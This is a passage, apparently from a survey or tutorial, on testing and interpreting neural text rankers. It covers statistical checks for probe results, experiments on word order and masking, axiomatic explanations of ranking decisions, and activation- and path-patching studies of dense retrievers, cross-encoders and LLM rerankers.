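A difference of 0.1 between two rankers on a text-manipulation probe could easily come from their random seeds. The difference of 0.96 between VBERT and EPIC on stopwords is much less likely to, because it is about 2.7 times the variation expected between one randomly chosen copy of each.

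The preference for machine text seems steadier. Huang and colleagues repeated their experiment on negatives with three seeds, and using labelled passages from other queries as negatives gave the weakest preference every time. However, this check used the average size of the preference over 14 datasets, ignoring its direction, so individual datasets may vary more.

Changing the seed tests only one source of variation. All five copies of VBERT were trained on MS MARCO, and the experiments on machine text show that training data can reverse a preference. A claim about an architecture therefore also requires testing copies trained on different data. Someone who can't retrain a ranker can still test the released version thoroughly and make a claim about that version alone.

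### Many tests and selected queries

ABNIRML's table of measure-and-match results contains 264 scores, from 11 rankers and 24 probes. If no ranker had any preference, testing each score at the 5 per cent level would still produce about 13 significant results. MacAvaney and colleagues avoid this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. They set the level for the whole table at 1 per cent, so each score had to reach p < 0.00004.

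Wang and colleagues report 18 perplexity estimates, for six retrievers on three datasets. Ten have p < 0.05, when about one would be expected by chance, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the whole set. Only four remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, so the study gives much weaker support for an effect in each retriever. On SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers, only one of the six estimates was significant even without the correction.

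A published table may also leave out tests that the researcher ran and discarded. A researcher who tries several thresholds δ, wordings of an edit or definitions of length, and reports only the one with the clearest result, is more likely to report a chance finding. One remedy is to develop the probe on half the queries, settle every choice, and then run it once on the other half.

The choice of queries can bias a result even when nobody selects them deliberately. MacAvaney and colleagues discarded style pairs with no shared noun phrase and summary pairs in which the summary and article shared no word from the headline, so their results describe only the remaining pairs. If rewording removes the shared phrase from the most heavily edited pairs, for example, the probe will underestimate the effect of heavy editing.

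Some queries also supply far more pairs than others. A query with 400 judged passages has 79,800 possible pairs, about 16 times as many as a query with 100, and can dominate an average over all pairs. Computing s for each query and then averaging over queries gives each query equal weight. If this average differs greatly from the average over all pairs, a few queries are probably responsible for the latter result.

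### A short checklist

- **Controls:** Run BM25 or another ranker that can't detect the property. Compare lengths and query-word counts within the pairs.
- **Relevance:** Have people grade a sample of both versions without knowing which is which.
- **Rival explanations:** For each one, find a comparison in which it predicts a different result.
- **Natural text:** Look for the same direction of effect in texts that people wrote or edited for other reasons.
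- **Collections:** Test at least two and report them separately.
- **Trained copies:** Use several seeds and training sets, or limit the claim to one released model.
- **Statistics:** Correct for every test run, average by query, and report how many pairs were discarded and why.

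## What a probe result says about what the model has learned

MacAvaney and colleagues found that VBERT tended to score passages lower after their words were shuffled (−0.38 on TREC). It is tempting to conclude that VBERT has learned to use word order and needs it to rank well. That conclusion takes several steps, and a different test applies to each:

| Claim | A test that could undermine it |
| --- | --- |
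| Shuffling lowered the score | Score several different shuffles of each passage |
| The loss of word order was the cause | Split and rejoin the passage without moving anything |
| The ranker also responds to order in ordinary text | Compare natural passages in which the order changes the meaning |
| The ranker learned this response | Run the same pairs before and after training |
| The ranker needs word order to rank well | Train a copy without word order and compare its accuracy |

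The checks in the previous section cover the first three claims. The fourth can be false even when a response is large and reliable. A cross-encoder that reads only 512 tokens gives the same score whatever comes after them, but its designers set that limit before training, so the model hasn't learned that endings are unimportant. A response can also emerge during training without being learned from the data. The five copies of VBERT responded differently to stopwords and punctuation even though they had all trained on the same examples.

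### The case for behavioural evidence

A score is the result of the ranker's whole computation. If one part of the network responds to term frequency and a later part cancels the response, a probe will correctly show that term frequency has no effect on the score. Someone who examined only the first part could easily conclude that it does.

The same pairs also work on very different rankers. MacAvaney and colleagues tested eleven, including BM25, cross-encoders, dense retrievers and a method based on decision trees. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* compared BM25 with GPT-5-mini, which was accessible only through OpenAI's interface. A description of one network's components would be hard to apply to either BM25 or GPT-5-mini.

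Claims about behaviour are also easy to refute. The claim that EPIC prefers shorter passages of equal relevance fits the TREC results, but the ANTIQUE pairs contradict it. Fayyaz and colleagues noticed several apparent biases in heatmaps showing how much each query and document token contributed to a score, then built document pairs that could have contradicted what the heatmaps suggested.

This strongly supports using probes to find out what a ranker's output depends on. It supports the last claim in the table much less, because a ranker can respond to a property it does not need.

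### Responding to word order without needing it

Rau and Kamps (2022), in *The Role of Complex NLP in Transformers for Text Ranking?*, tested whether BERT ranks well because it uses word order. They trained cross-encoders on MS MARCO and had them rerank candidates for the TREC 2020 queries and for Robust04, an older collection of news articles. In some versions they shuffled the tokens within each query and each passage. In another they removed BERT's position embeddings, the part of its input that indicates where each token stands. These are the nDCG@10 scores:

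| Training text | Test text | TREC 2020 | Robust04 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal order | Normal order | 0.690 | 0.443 |
| Normal order | Shuffled | 0.518 | 0.367 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 0.667 | 0.437 |
| Shuffled | Normal order | 0.653 | 0.456 |
| No position information | No position information | 0.663 | 0.462 |

BM25 scored 0.480 on TREC 2020, and the ordinary cross-encoder scored 0.210 higher. Shuffling the test text removed 82 per cent of that advantage, but the version that received no position information during ranking training kept 88 per cent of it. On Robust04, that version scored slightly higher than the ordinary one.

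Two hypothetical rankers show how both results can hold. Let m be the number of query words in a passage and o the number that appear in their usual order. Suppose these counts are always equal in ordinary passages. One ranker computes m + o and the other 2m, so their scores match on every ordinary passage. If shuffling a passage with four query words reduces o to 0, the first ranker's score drops from 8 to 4 and the second's stays at 8. The first ranker is sensitive to word order even though scoring ordinary passages doesn't require it.

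This example cannot account for the whole loss of accuracy. Rau and Kamps shuffled every passage, whereas MacAvaney and colleagues compared a shuffled passage with its original. If shuffling lowered all scores equally, the ranking would stay the same. The first ranker in the invented example would still order shuffled passages correctly by m. The actual cross-encoder did not, so shuffling must have changed some scores much more than others. One likely reason is that BERT represents each word using its context, and this copy had never trained on shuffled text. Rau and Kamps also moved tokens rather than whole words, which scattered the three fragments of a word like "bleach". Training on shuffled text gave the model a chance to adapt.

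Rau and Kamps conclude that syntax is not critical to BERT's effectiveness as a reranker. The evidence supports this for ranking training on these benchmarks, with two reservations. First, all the models began with BERT's original pretraining on text in normal order, which may have been essential for learning what words mean. Repeating that pretraining without word order would have required too much computation. Second, the small drop on TREC 2020 was not statistically significant, but the test had only 54 queries and could have missed a modest loss.

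The two studies also seem to disagree about where the sensitivity to order comes from. MacAvaney and colleagues attribute it to ranking training, because SBERT, which had no such training, hardly reacted to shuffling. Rau and Kamps compared BERT's internal vectors for normal and reordered versions of the same input. The similarity (maximum 1) rose from 0.44 before ranking training to 0.54 after it, which suggests that this training made BERT *less* sensitive to order. Both could be right, because a vector can change without affecting the score.

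### Hiding words instead of moving them

In a companion study, Rau and Kamps (2022), in *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?*, asked which words a BERT cross-encoder needs. They replaced the other words in each passage with blanks and did not retrain the model:

| Words left in the passage | nDCG@10 |
| --- | --- |
| All words | 0.693 |
| Only the query words | 0.499 |
| All except the query words | 0.317 |

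BM25 scored 0.496 in this study, so the query words alone were enough for the cross-encoder to do as well as BM25, but it needed the other words to do better. Without any query words, BM25 would have nothing to match, whereas Rau and Kamps say the cross-encoder could still rank passages sensibly. They report no score for a random order, which would help to show how useful a ranking that scores 0.317 is.

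These figures describe a model given input unlike its training data, as in the second row of the shuffling results. Accuracy there rose from 0.518 to 0.667 once the model had trained on shuffled text, and a copy trained on passages without query words might likewise score well above 0.317. The blanks also remove less information than they seem to, because BERT's pretraining consisted largely of predicting hidden words from their context. Given "Cut ____ last a week in a vase", it may well infer that the missing word names a flower.

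### One preference, several possible causes

Word Mover's Distance and the T5 rankers both tended to favour passages with the correct answer. MacAvaney and colleagues attribute this preference to similarity between word vectors in Word Mover's Distance and to facts learned during pretraining in the T5 rankers.

A single explanation could account for the scores of both Word Mover's Distance and T5-large. Across the five types of answer that MacAvaney and colleagues tested, the strength of their preferences followed the same order, from weakest for people to strongest for organisations. This may be because T5 also relied on associations between words, or because some wrong answers are easier to reject by any method.

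A further probe could distinguish between the explanations by using only questions for which Word Mover's Distance ranks the wrong answer higher. For example, the vector for "Sydney" may be closer to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" than the one for "Canberra". T5 should tend to rank Sydney higher if it relies on similar associations, but should rank Canberra higher if it uses the fact that Canberra is the capital.

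A stricter test would pair two questions with the same two answers, as NevIR does. The questions could be "Who wrote the novel Jaws?" (Peter Benchley) and "Who directed the film Jaws?" (Steven Spielberg). Both names are strongly associated with the title, so a ranker that relied on that association alone would rank the same name first both times. A ranker that reversed the order must have used the difference between the questions. It might still have relied on associations such as the one between "directed" and "Spielberg", so the questions should also be ones that Word Mover's Distance gets wrong. Even if T5 passed both tests, it would be unclear whether it stores anything like a list of facts or just has richer associations between phrases.

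Low scores on NevIR are similarly ambiguous. Weller and colleagues interpret them as a failure to take account of negation, but van den Elsen and colleagues point out that the original study lacked a control to distinguish this from difficulty with unfamiliar input. Rankers rarely have to choose between two nearly identical paragraphs. Pairs that differ only in a date or a place would provide the control. If a ranker handled those well and still failed on negation, the original interpretation would be much stronger.

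### Averages that hide subgroups

An average can hide large changes on individual tasks, as it does in the shuffling study by Rau and Kamps. They also trained BERT on eight language-understanding tasks after sorting the tokens of each text into a fixed, meaningless order. The average score stayed at about 78, but accuracy at recognising the sentiment of a sentence fell from 91.6 to 85.6, and accuracy on WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to, rose from 43.6 to 56.3. Saying that BERT doesn't need word order for language tasks would fairly summarise the average, but it would not describe the sentiment task well.

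A benchmark may also contain few cases in which the property matters. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, point out that the words "chef", "chopped" and "onion" alone are usually enough to tell who did what. They therefore studied unusual sentences like "The onion chopped the chef", where only the order reveals it. For these sentences, word order was crucial to how BERT's later layers represented the nouns.

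For a ranker, the equivalent is a query such as "flights from Paris to London". A cross-encoder without position information, however it is trained, must give the same score to the passages "flights from Paris to London" and "flights from London to Paris", because they contain the same tokens. If such queries make up 1 per cent of a test set, failing on all of them can lower average accuracy by at most 0.01. Researchers who want to claim that a ranker doesn't need a property should therefore test cases in which nothing else can replace it.

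The masking study found another hidden subgroup, made up of passages that the cross-encoder underrated even though it was much more accurate than BM25 overall. Of the highly relevant passages that the cross-encoder ranked between 11th and 100th, 12 per cent had been in BM25's top ten.

### Properties that interact

Two properties interact if the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether surrounding a sentence with unrelated text reduces the benefit of an answer in that sentence. This takes four versions of the document (the scores are invented):

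| | No unrelated text | With unrelated text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer present | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| Answer absent | 6.0 | 3.5 |

The answer adds 3.0 points in the first column and 0.5 in the second. The interaction is the difference between these effects:

$$I=(4.0-3.5)-(9.0-6.0)=-2.5$$

If I were zero, the unrelated text would lower both versions equally and leave the benefit of the answer unchanged.

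Fayyaz and colleagues describe their combined test as a study of how biases interact. In it, a short document without the answer usually beat a longer one that contained it, but purely additive effects could produce the same outcome. The test lacks a document with the same unrelated text as the longer one, but with a sentence that names the subject of the query and not the answer. Adding that version would show how much the answer still raised the score when surrounded by unrelated text. The comparison should use raw scores from one retriever, since effect scores can't be added together.

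Properties can also mask each other's effects without interacting. Fayyaz and colleagues found that Contriever's average score rose with the number of times a document mentioned the query's subject and fell with the document's length. Longer documents usually contain more mentions. Comparing long and short documents without controlling for mentions could therefore show no effect of length, even though both properties affect the score.

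BERT rankers do badly on retrieval axioms, perhaps partly because each axiom is tested separately. *Pathway to Relevance* argues that separate tests can give a false impression because BERT combines many signals, and it recommends testing the axioms in combination.

### Predicting a ranker's decisions from axioms

In *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Völske, Bondarenko and colleagues (2021) combined 20 axioms to predict which of two documents a ranker would place higher. Predicting a ranker's decisions tests an explanation more directly than asking whether it sounds plausible. Anand and colleagues use the term "fidelity" for the degree to which an explanation can reproduce a model's decisions.

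Each axiom gave each pair of documents a value of +1 or −1, depending on which document it favoured, or 0 if it favoured neither. Völske and colleagues loosened the axioms so that they would apply to real documents. TFC1, for example, required the documents' lengths to be within 10 per cent of each other and their term frequencies to differ by at least 10 per cent. The researchers then trained a random forest, which combines the results of many small decision trees, to predict the ranker's choice from the 20 values. They fitted one forest per query, for 100 queries from each of two collections, and tested each forest on pairs not used to train it.

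The table shows the share of pairs predicted correctly. Guessing would give 0.50. PL2 and TF-IDF are older formulas based on word counts. The last five rows are neural rankers, of which only BERT-3S and DAI-MaxP use BERT.

| Ranker | Robust04 | MS MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| PL2 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| TF-IDF | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| MatchPyramid | 0.67 | not tested |
| DRMM | 0.68 | not tested |
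| PACRR-DRMM | 0.72 | not tested |
| BERT-3S | not tested | 0.61 |
| DAI-MaxP | not tested | 0.59 |

The forests beat chance with every ranker, but only slightly on MS MARCO. They failed mainly on pairs with similar scores, where their accuracy was poor on both collections. Pairs with large score differences were much easier to predict.

That weakness matters most at the top of a ranking. The researchers used all 190 pairs from the top 20 documents and 1 per cent of the remaining pairs from the top 1,000, about 5,000 pairs, so the accuracy figures mostly reflect documents far apart in the ranking. For the query "piracy", the forests predicted DRMM's choices well overall, but the axioms agreed poorly with the order of its first ten results. The test pairs also came from the same queries as the training pairs, so the figures don't show how well an explanation would apply to a new query.

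The axioms' accuracy can be low even for a ranker that is easy to understand. BM25 has a known formula, but the axioms predicted only 75 per cent of its decisions on Robust04, barely more than for PACRR-DRMM. Much of the problem came from the axioms' conditions. Even after they were loosened, only about 7 per cent of pairs on Robust04 met the length condition for the term-frequency axioms.

Völske and colleagues then gave the forests the choices of other word-counting formulas as inputs, alongside the 20 axioms. With the choices of two formulas added, the forests predicted the third formula's choices more than 99 per cent of the time, but predictions for the neural rankers improved only moderately. This difference is better evidence that the neural rankers use something beyond word counts.

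### Later approximations

In *Explain like I am BM25*, Llordes, Ganguly and colleagues (2023) kept BM25 as the simple model and changed the query instead. For each query, they searched for a set of words that would make BM25 return the same top ten passages as a neural ranker. For "what is the most popular food in switzerland", the words that brought BM25's results closest to those of the cross-encoder monoT5 included "dish", "serv" (a shortened form of "serve") and "vacherin", a Swiss cheese.

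With the original queries, BM25 shared roughly three of its top ten passages with each of the five neural rankers. With the new queries, it shared about seven. Its nDCG also rose from 0.460 to between 0.605 and 0.676, while the neural rankers scored between 0.654 and 0.730.

This is a good fit but a weak test of prediction, because Llordes and colleagues chose the words from the neural ranker's own top passages and measured success on those same passages. A word like "vacherin" may help BM25 find a particular passage that monoT5 ranked highly for some other reason. One could check this by adding "vacherin" to new passages about Swiss food, adding the name of a different cheese to control copies, and seeing whether monoT5 scores the "vacherin" versions higher.

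*Pathway to Relevance* reports a closer fit for one cross-encoder, using quantities taken from inside the network. A linear combination of these quantities had a median correlation of 0.84 with the ranker's scores on test data, against 0.46 for BM25. The approximation also reached 88.4 per cent of the cross-encoder's nDCG, which is less impressive than it looks because a version with random features reached 69 per cent. The correlation is the more relevant result, since two rankers can have similar nDCG while choosing different documents.

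Pandian, Ganguly and MacAvaney (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Neural Rankers*, tested explanations without a second model. They found the sentence in each passage whose removal changed the score most, then had the ranker reorder its top ten passages using only those sentences. If the sentences had captured what determined the ranking, the order should have stayed nearly the same. The average rank correlation with the original order was between 0.29 and 0.45 for four neural rankers, and only 0.40 for BM25, even though its scoring formula is known. The measure therefore seems to capture how much the ranking depends on a single sentence in each passage, rather than how well people understand the ranker.

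### Accurate predictions from the wrong properties

An explanation can predict a ranker's choices using properties that the ranker ignores. PL2 counts only exact matches with query words. But when Völske and colleagues examined pairs of documents with large differences in PL2 scores, two versions of STMC1, an axiom that favours documents with words *related* to the query, were among the most useful axioms for predicting PL2's choices. Documents with many related words also tend to contain the query words themselves, which could explain why STMC1 was useful. Völske and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations can work for "somewhat incidental" reasons.

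Adding a synonym of a query word to a document would expose the mistake. If PL2 rewarded related words, the document's score should rise, but PL2's formula gives no credit for synonyms, so it would not. The mistake is hard to notice in natural documents because the two properties occur together. An explanation fitted to natural documents should therefore also be required to predict the effects of edits that separate the two properties.

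Even success on edited documents would not show which computation the model performs. The invented rankers that computed m + o and 2m agreed on every ordinary passage, and an edit could tell them apart only because they give different scores on some possible input. Two other methods may give the same score on every possible input, so no edit could tell them apart. For example, a ranker could add up a passage's word matches from left to right or from right to left, or look up each score in an enormous table.

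In practice, rankers that perform similarly can differ internally. The BERT models that Rau and Kamps trained with and without word order had nearly the same accuracy, but their internal representations diverged, especially in the last layer. If a formula accurately predicts a ranker's behaviour, that can justify saying the ranker behaves *as if* it computed the formula, at least on inputs like those tested. Testing whether it does compute the formula requires experiments that change the network's internal activations.

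## What looking inside the model adds

Experiments that change a ranker's activations while it scores a document are part of mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines this field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

BERT-based rankers and LLM rerankers are transformers, networks that process a text in a series of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the token's vector, so later layers can use what earlier layers added. Researchers number layers and heads from zero and write head 3 of layer 2 as "head 2.3".

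### Three runs of the same ranker

Suppose a passage about snow in New York scores higher for the query "average snowfall nyc" when someone adds the word "snowfall" to the end. Activation patching looks for the parts of the network responsible for the increase. It takes three runs:

1. **Baseline run.** The ranker scores a copy of the passage that ends with a filler word such as "a", which keeps the two copies the same length.
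2. **Perturbed run.** The ranker scores the copy that ends with the extra "snowfall", and the researcher saves its activations.
3. **Patched run.** The ranker scores the baseline copy again, but this time the researcher replaces one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with the saved one.

The normalised effect is the share of the score difference that the replacement restores:

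$$\text{effect}=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{baseline}}{\text{perturbed}-\text{baseline}}$$

If the three scores are 100 (baseline), 104 (perturbed) and 103 (patched), the effect is 3/4, or 0.75. An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change the score, and an effect of 1 means it restored the whole increase. The effects of different heads need not add up to 1, because an early head can change the output of a later one, so patching either may restore the same three points.

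Dividing by the score difference causes trouble when that difference is small or has the wrong sign, as these invented scores show:

| Baseline | Perturbed | Patched | Normalised effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 104 | 103 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 100.1 | 100.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 98 | 99 | 0.5 |

In the second row, a patch that adds half a point gets an effect of 5, enough to dominate an average over many pairs. In the third, the extra word and the patch both lower the score, yet the effect is positive. Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025) encountered this problem in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, with texts that did not change the score in the expected direction. They point out that the measure assumes the edit always has the same kind of effect.

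### Term frequency in a dense retriever

Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, adapted activation patching to retrieval and used it to look for TFC1, the axiom that favours more occurrences of a query word. They studied TAS-B, a dense retriever with six layers of 12 heads, partly because a small model needs fewer runs. For each of about 6,800 MS MARCO queries, they added a query word to the end of each of the top 100 passages. They kept the 100 queries whose scores changed most on average, leaving 10,000 pairs.

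They began by patching a token's whole vector at the start of each layer. In the early layers, patching the extra word and earlier occurrences of the same word had the largest effects. By the last two layers, the effect had moved to the special token at the front of the passage, whose vector TAS-B compares with the query.

Patching one head at a time singled out heads 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8 from the 72. Patching in all four raised the baseline copy's score above that of the copy with the extra word. Disabling them made the ranker perform significantly worse. In heads 0.9 and 1.6, the extra word attended mostly to other occurrences of the same word. TAS-B encodes a passage without the query, so these heads can detect only that a word is repeated. Whether the repetition helps depends on the later comparison with the query's vector.

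The four heads had a large effect on the top tenth of passages for each query and almost none on the bottom tenth. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads strengthen an existing sign of relevance rather than create one. They suggest this could also explain why they found no important heads in a second experiment, in which they replaced every occurrence of a query word with filler.

### Two reproductions

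In *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, Van Marken and Petcu repeated the work and found a mistake in the original code. The code did not put the filler word in the position that the original paper describes, so the two copies differed in more than their last word. With the filler in the right place, the extra word mattered more than the earlier occurrences, and three heads stood out instead of four: 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3. Savolainen and colleagues, who used the dataset as they received it, found the original four.

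Both teams also added the query word to the beginning of the passage. Van Marken and Petcu found that the same three heads now had negative effects. Savolainen and colleagues found that most heads had effects near zero, and that three of the original four had the lowest effects. If a head simply tracked term frequency, its effect should not change sign when the extra word moves, so these heads must do something more complicated than their label suggests.

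Van Marken and Petcu, who left the replacement experiment out of their study, also give a simpler reason to distrust it. Only about 10 per cent of the documents had any replacements (1,837 in 1,029 documents). In the other 90 per cent, the two copies were identical, so there was no difference in score for any head to restore. The experiment's failure to find important heads is therefore weak evidence about whether the heads only strengthen existing signs of relevance.

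Their own extension tested TFC2, the axiom of diminishing returns, by adding the same word up to ten times and comparing passages with K added copies to passages with K + 1. One more copy lowered the score in about 8 per cent of pairs when K was 1, and in 39 per cent when K was 10. With δ = 0 and no ties, the effect score for an extra copy would fall from +0.84 to +0.22. The scores alone are therefore enough to show that TAS-B's preference for repetition weakens greatly as copies are added.

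They removed the pairs that broke TFC1 before patching, so their results for the heads cover only cases in which repetition helped. The effects of heads 1.0 and 1.9 grew with K, but by less each time, and they take this as evidence that the heads follow TFC2. This evidence is weak if the effects are normalised. A head that always adds one point has an effect of 0.25 when the extra copy adds four points in total, and 0.5 when it adds two. Its normalised effect therefore grows as the returns diminish.

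### The 100 most responsive queries

Chen and colleagues selected queries for which the added word changed the score, because adding a word like "the" may hardly change it, leaving little to trace. This selection also favours informative words such as "snowfall".

But the chosen queries are only about 1.5 per cent of those available. Suppose an extra query word adds four points for these 100 queries and almost nothing for the other 6,700. Patching could identify the heads behind the four-point increase, but this wouldn't show that TAS-B generally rewards term frequency, or that the same heads handle it for ordinary queries. The 39 per cent of pairs that violated TFC1 also came from these 100 queries. A random sample might contain even more violations, since the selection favoured queries for which adding the word once had a large effect.

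*MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software package for patching rankers, gives some evidence that choosing responsive queries affects the result. The study used 1,000 texts from the TREC 2019 and 2020 judgements, covering every relevance grade, and again added query words. In a dense retriever, the effects were spread over many heads and none stood out. In a cross-encoder, several heads responded consistently, mostly in the final layers. Because the texts and the way of choosing words differed from those of the earlier study, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of choosing responsive queries. It does suggest that a few dominant heads are not a general feature of dense retrievers. A better test would be to patch TAS-B on a random sample of queries and report how the result varies with the size of the score change.

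### Tracing a BM25-like computation

Activation patching shows that a head affects the score but not how. Head 1.6 might act on the final vector directly, or it might change the input to head 3.8. Path patching separates these possibilities by following one connection at a time, from a sender to a receiver. After the baseline and perturbed runs, the researcher runs the baseline text again with the sender's activation replaced by its value from the perturbed run. Only the receiver recomputes its output, and everything else is held at its baseline value. The researcher then inserts the receiver's new output into a fourth, otherwise ordinary run on the baseline text and measures the change in score.

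Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, an earlier version of *Pathway to Relevance*, used this method on a MiniLM cross-encoder with 12 layers. They started from the score and worked backwards, using pairs in which one passage had an extra query word ("Quebec") or a related word ("Toronto"). They describe a computation in three stages:

- Thirteen "matching heads" in layers 0 to 8 link query words to identical or similar words in the passage.
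- Two heads, 8.10 and 9.11, spread information about the rarer query words to all the query tokens.
- Four heads in layer 10 pass the information from the query tokens to the special token at the front, which determines the score.

Several measurements support this account. In the matching heads, the average correlation between attention and the similarity of two tokens was 0.50, compared with 0.13 in other heads. When the researchers replaced the matching heads' outputs with average values, the mean score of passages with an extra query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4. Attention rose sharply with the first occurrence of a query word and much more slowly with later ones, like BM25's term-frequency fraction. In three of the four final heads, the front token's attention to a query word rose with the word's IDF, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.88.

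They found word rarity in the embedding matrix, the table of vectors that the network looks up for each token before its first layer. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix W into a sum of simpler ones, in order of size:

$$W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots$$

The vector u₁ contains one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers had a correlation of −0.71 with IDF. To test whether the ranker used them, Lu and colleagues changed the number for one query word. For the query "computer science department number", they could change the number for "computer" and then score a document that consisted only of that word repeated. The score generally rose when they made the word count as rarer and generally fell when they made it count as more common. The trend reversed over part of the range in both directions, and such documents are very unlike ordinary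 text. The result is still stronger evidence than the correlation alone that the ranker uses these numbers, because changing them changed the score.

Finally, they tested whether the pieces they had found could account for the ranker's scores. If rᵢ is the rarity value of query word i and mᵢ is the total attention it gives the passage in the matching heads, weighted by head, their approximation has the form

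$$\hat R(q,d)=\sum_i\left(a_i r_i+b_i m_i+c_i r_i m_i\right)$$

The product rᵢmᵢ plays the role of IDF times term frequency. On held-out MS MARCO pairs, the approximation had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranker's scores, against 0.42 for BM25. The approximation leaves about a third of the variation in the ranker's scores unexplained. The later test on 12 collections used new weights for each query length, fitted on data from those collections, so it does not show that one fixed formula works everywhere.

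The account of document length is less complete. When Lu and colleagues added irrelevant sentences, the ranker's score fell, as it would with BM25, but attention in the matching heads rose. They suppose that later parts of the network turn this signal into a penalty, but they did not trace how. They also left the feed-forward networks for future work and accept that the ranker may implement other word-matching formulas that resemble BM25. It is fair to call the ranker's rarity-weighted matching "BM25-like", but too strong to say that the network contains BM25.

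Lu and colleagues' description also covers only one model. Vast and colleagues compared the same MiniLM ranker with two larger BERT cross-encoders, using methods that need less computation than patching. In all three, information passed between query and passage in the early and middle layers. The front token then received this information mostly from the query tokens in MiniLM, as Lu and colleagues had found, but from both query and passage in the larger models. MiniLM also relied on much the same components in every collection, while the most important components of the larger models changed from one unfamiliar collection to the next.

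### Patching language models that judge relevance

In *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, Liu, Mao and Wen (2025) patched Llama-3.1-8B while it answered yes-or-no questions about relevance. They used 100 MS MARCO queries, each with one relevant and one non-relevant passage. Instead of a score, they measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no".

Patches at the passage and query tokens had their largest effects in early layers, patches at the instructions in middle layers, and patches at the last token from about layer 15 on. Llama's results were similar whether it had to assess one passage or compare two, and the progression across layers was much the same in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that language models share a general mechanism for judging relevance.

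To test whether the heads they had found were necessary, they replaced the outputs of 80 of Llama's 1,024 heads with average values. F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.91 to 0.47, about the level of guessing. Disabling 80 random heads had no effect. When Llama reranked BM25's results, disabling the selected heads lowered nDCG from 0.62 to 0.51, which was BM25's own score.

The breakdown by position is more revealing:

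| Heads disabled | F1, one passage per prompt |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.91 |
| Top 20 at the passage | 0.90 |
| Top 20 at the query | 0.81 |
| Top 20 at the instructions | 0.78 |
| Top 20 at the last token | 0.55 |

The model produces its answer at the last token, where Liu and colleagues found that one influential head directly promotes the words "yes" and "no". Much of the damage may therefore come from preventing the model from answering in the required form, rather than from removing its ability to recognise relevance. Liu and colleagues also suggest that other parts of the network hold copies of the passage information, so the small loss from the passage heads doesn't mean that the passage is unimportant.

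Chen and colleagues changed one word, whereas Liu and colleagues replaced the entire passage because a small edit rarely makes a relevant passage irrelevant. The passages in Liu and colleagues' pairs therefore differ in wording, topic and much else, and patching traces the combined effect of these differences. It cannot show which heads respond to term frequency unless the passages differ only in term frequency.

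### Where fine-tuning changes a reranker

In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) studied where in a model the ability to rank develops. They examined RankLLaMA-7B, a reranker made by fine-tuning Llama 2 with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them. On 50 queries with 100 candidates each, the original model scored 0.199 on nDCG and the fine-tuned model scored 0.911.

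Perlman and colleagues restored the original attention weights in selected layers, which harmed the ranking most in and around layers 10 to 18. When they kept the new attention weights in only six neighbouring layers of this region, the model still recovered more than half of the total gain. However, the feed-forward networks kept their new weights throughout. They report no score for a model with new feed-forward weights and no new attention weights, so some of the recovered gain may not come from the selected layers. The task was also easy, since the 99 non-relevant candidates for each query were random passages.

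In the same region, fine-tuning increased attention to rare words and attention from passage tokens to query tokens. Across groups of six layers, the increase in attention to rare words had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the gain from keeping the fine-tuned weights. "Rare" here means any word outside roughly the 180 most frequent, so the result is better read as a shift of attention from stopwords to content words. Perlman and colleagues call their account correlational. They show that restoring the weights changes the ranking, but not that the new attention patterns cause the change.

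### What classifiers find in LLM rerankers

Vast and colleagues summarise the finding from *Probing Ranking LLMs* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan, 2025) that LLM rerankers encode query-word coverage but not BM25 scores. Chowdhury and colleagues recorded the activations of four rerankers with 7 to 13 billion parameters for passages retrieved by BM25. For each layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens and trained a separate linear regression to predict each property.

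The best regressions explained 95 to 98 per cent of the variation in how many query words a passage covered. Average term frequency, adjusted for length, was also easy to recover from RankLLaMA-7B, but BM25 scores, passage length and the total number of query-word occurrences were not. The four models gave broadly similar results.

The failure to recover the BM25 score is hard to interpret. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated IDF from the 100 passages retrieved for each query, but the rerankers processed one passage at a time and had no information about how common a word was in the other 99. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a different property based on the same IDF values was easy to recover. A linear regression can also miss information that the network stores in a non-linear form. And a ranker can use matching and rarity, as MiniLM does, without computing a number close to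 the BM25 score.

To check whether the rerankers use these properties, they also estimated how much the associated final-layer neurons contributed to the ranking. The contribution of the identified groups was in the 95th percentile for 79 of 100 query–passage pairs in the 7B model and 84 in the 13B model. This makes it more likely that the rerankers use these neurons, but not necessarily for query-word coverage, since the neurons may also carry other information.

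### Why patching starts with a behavioural comparison

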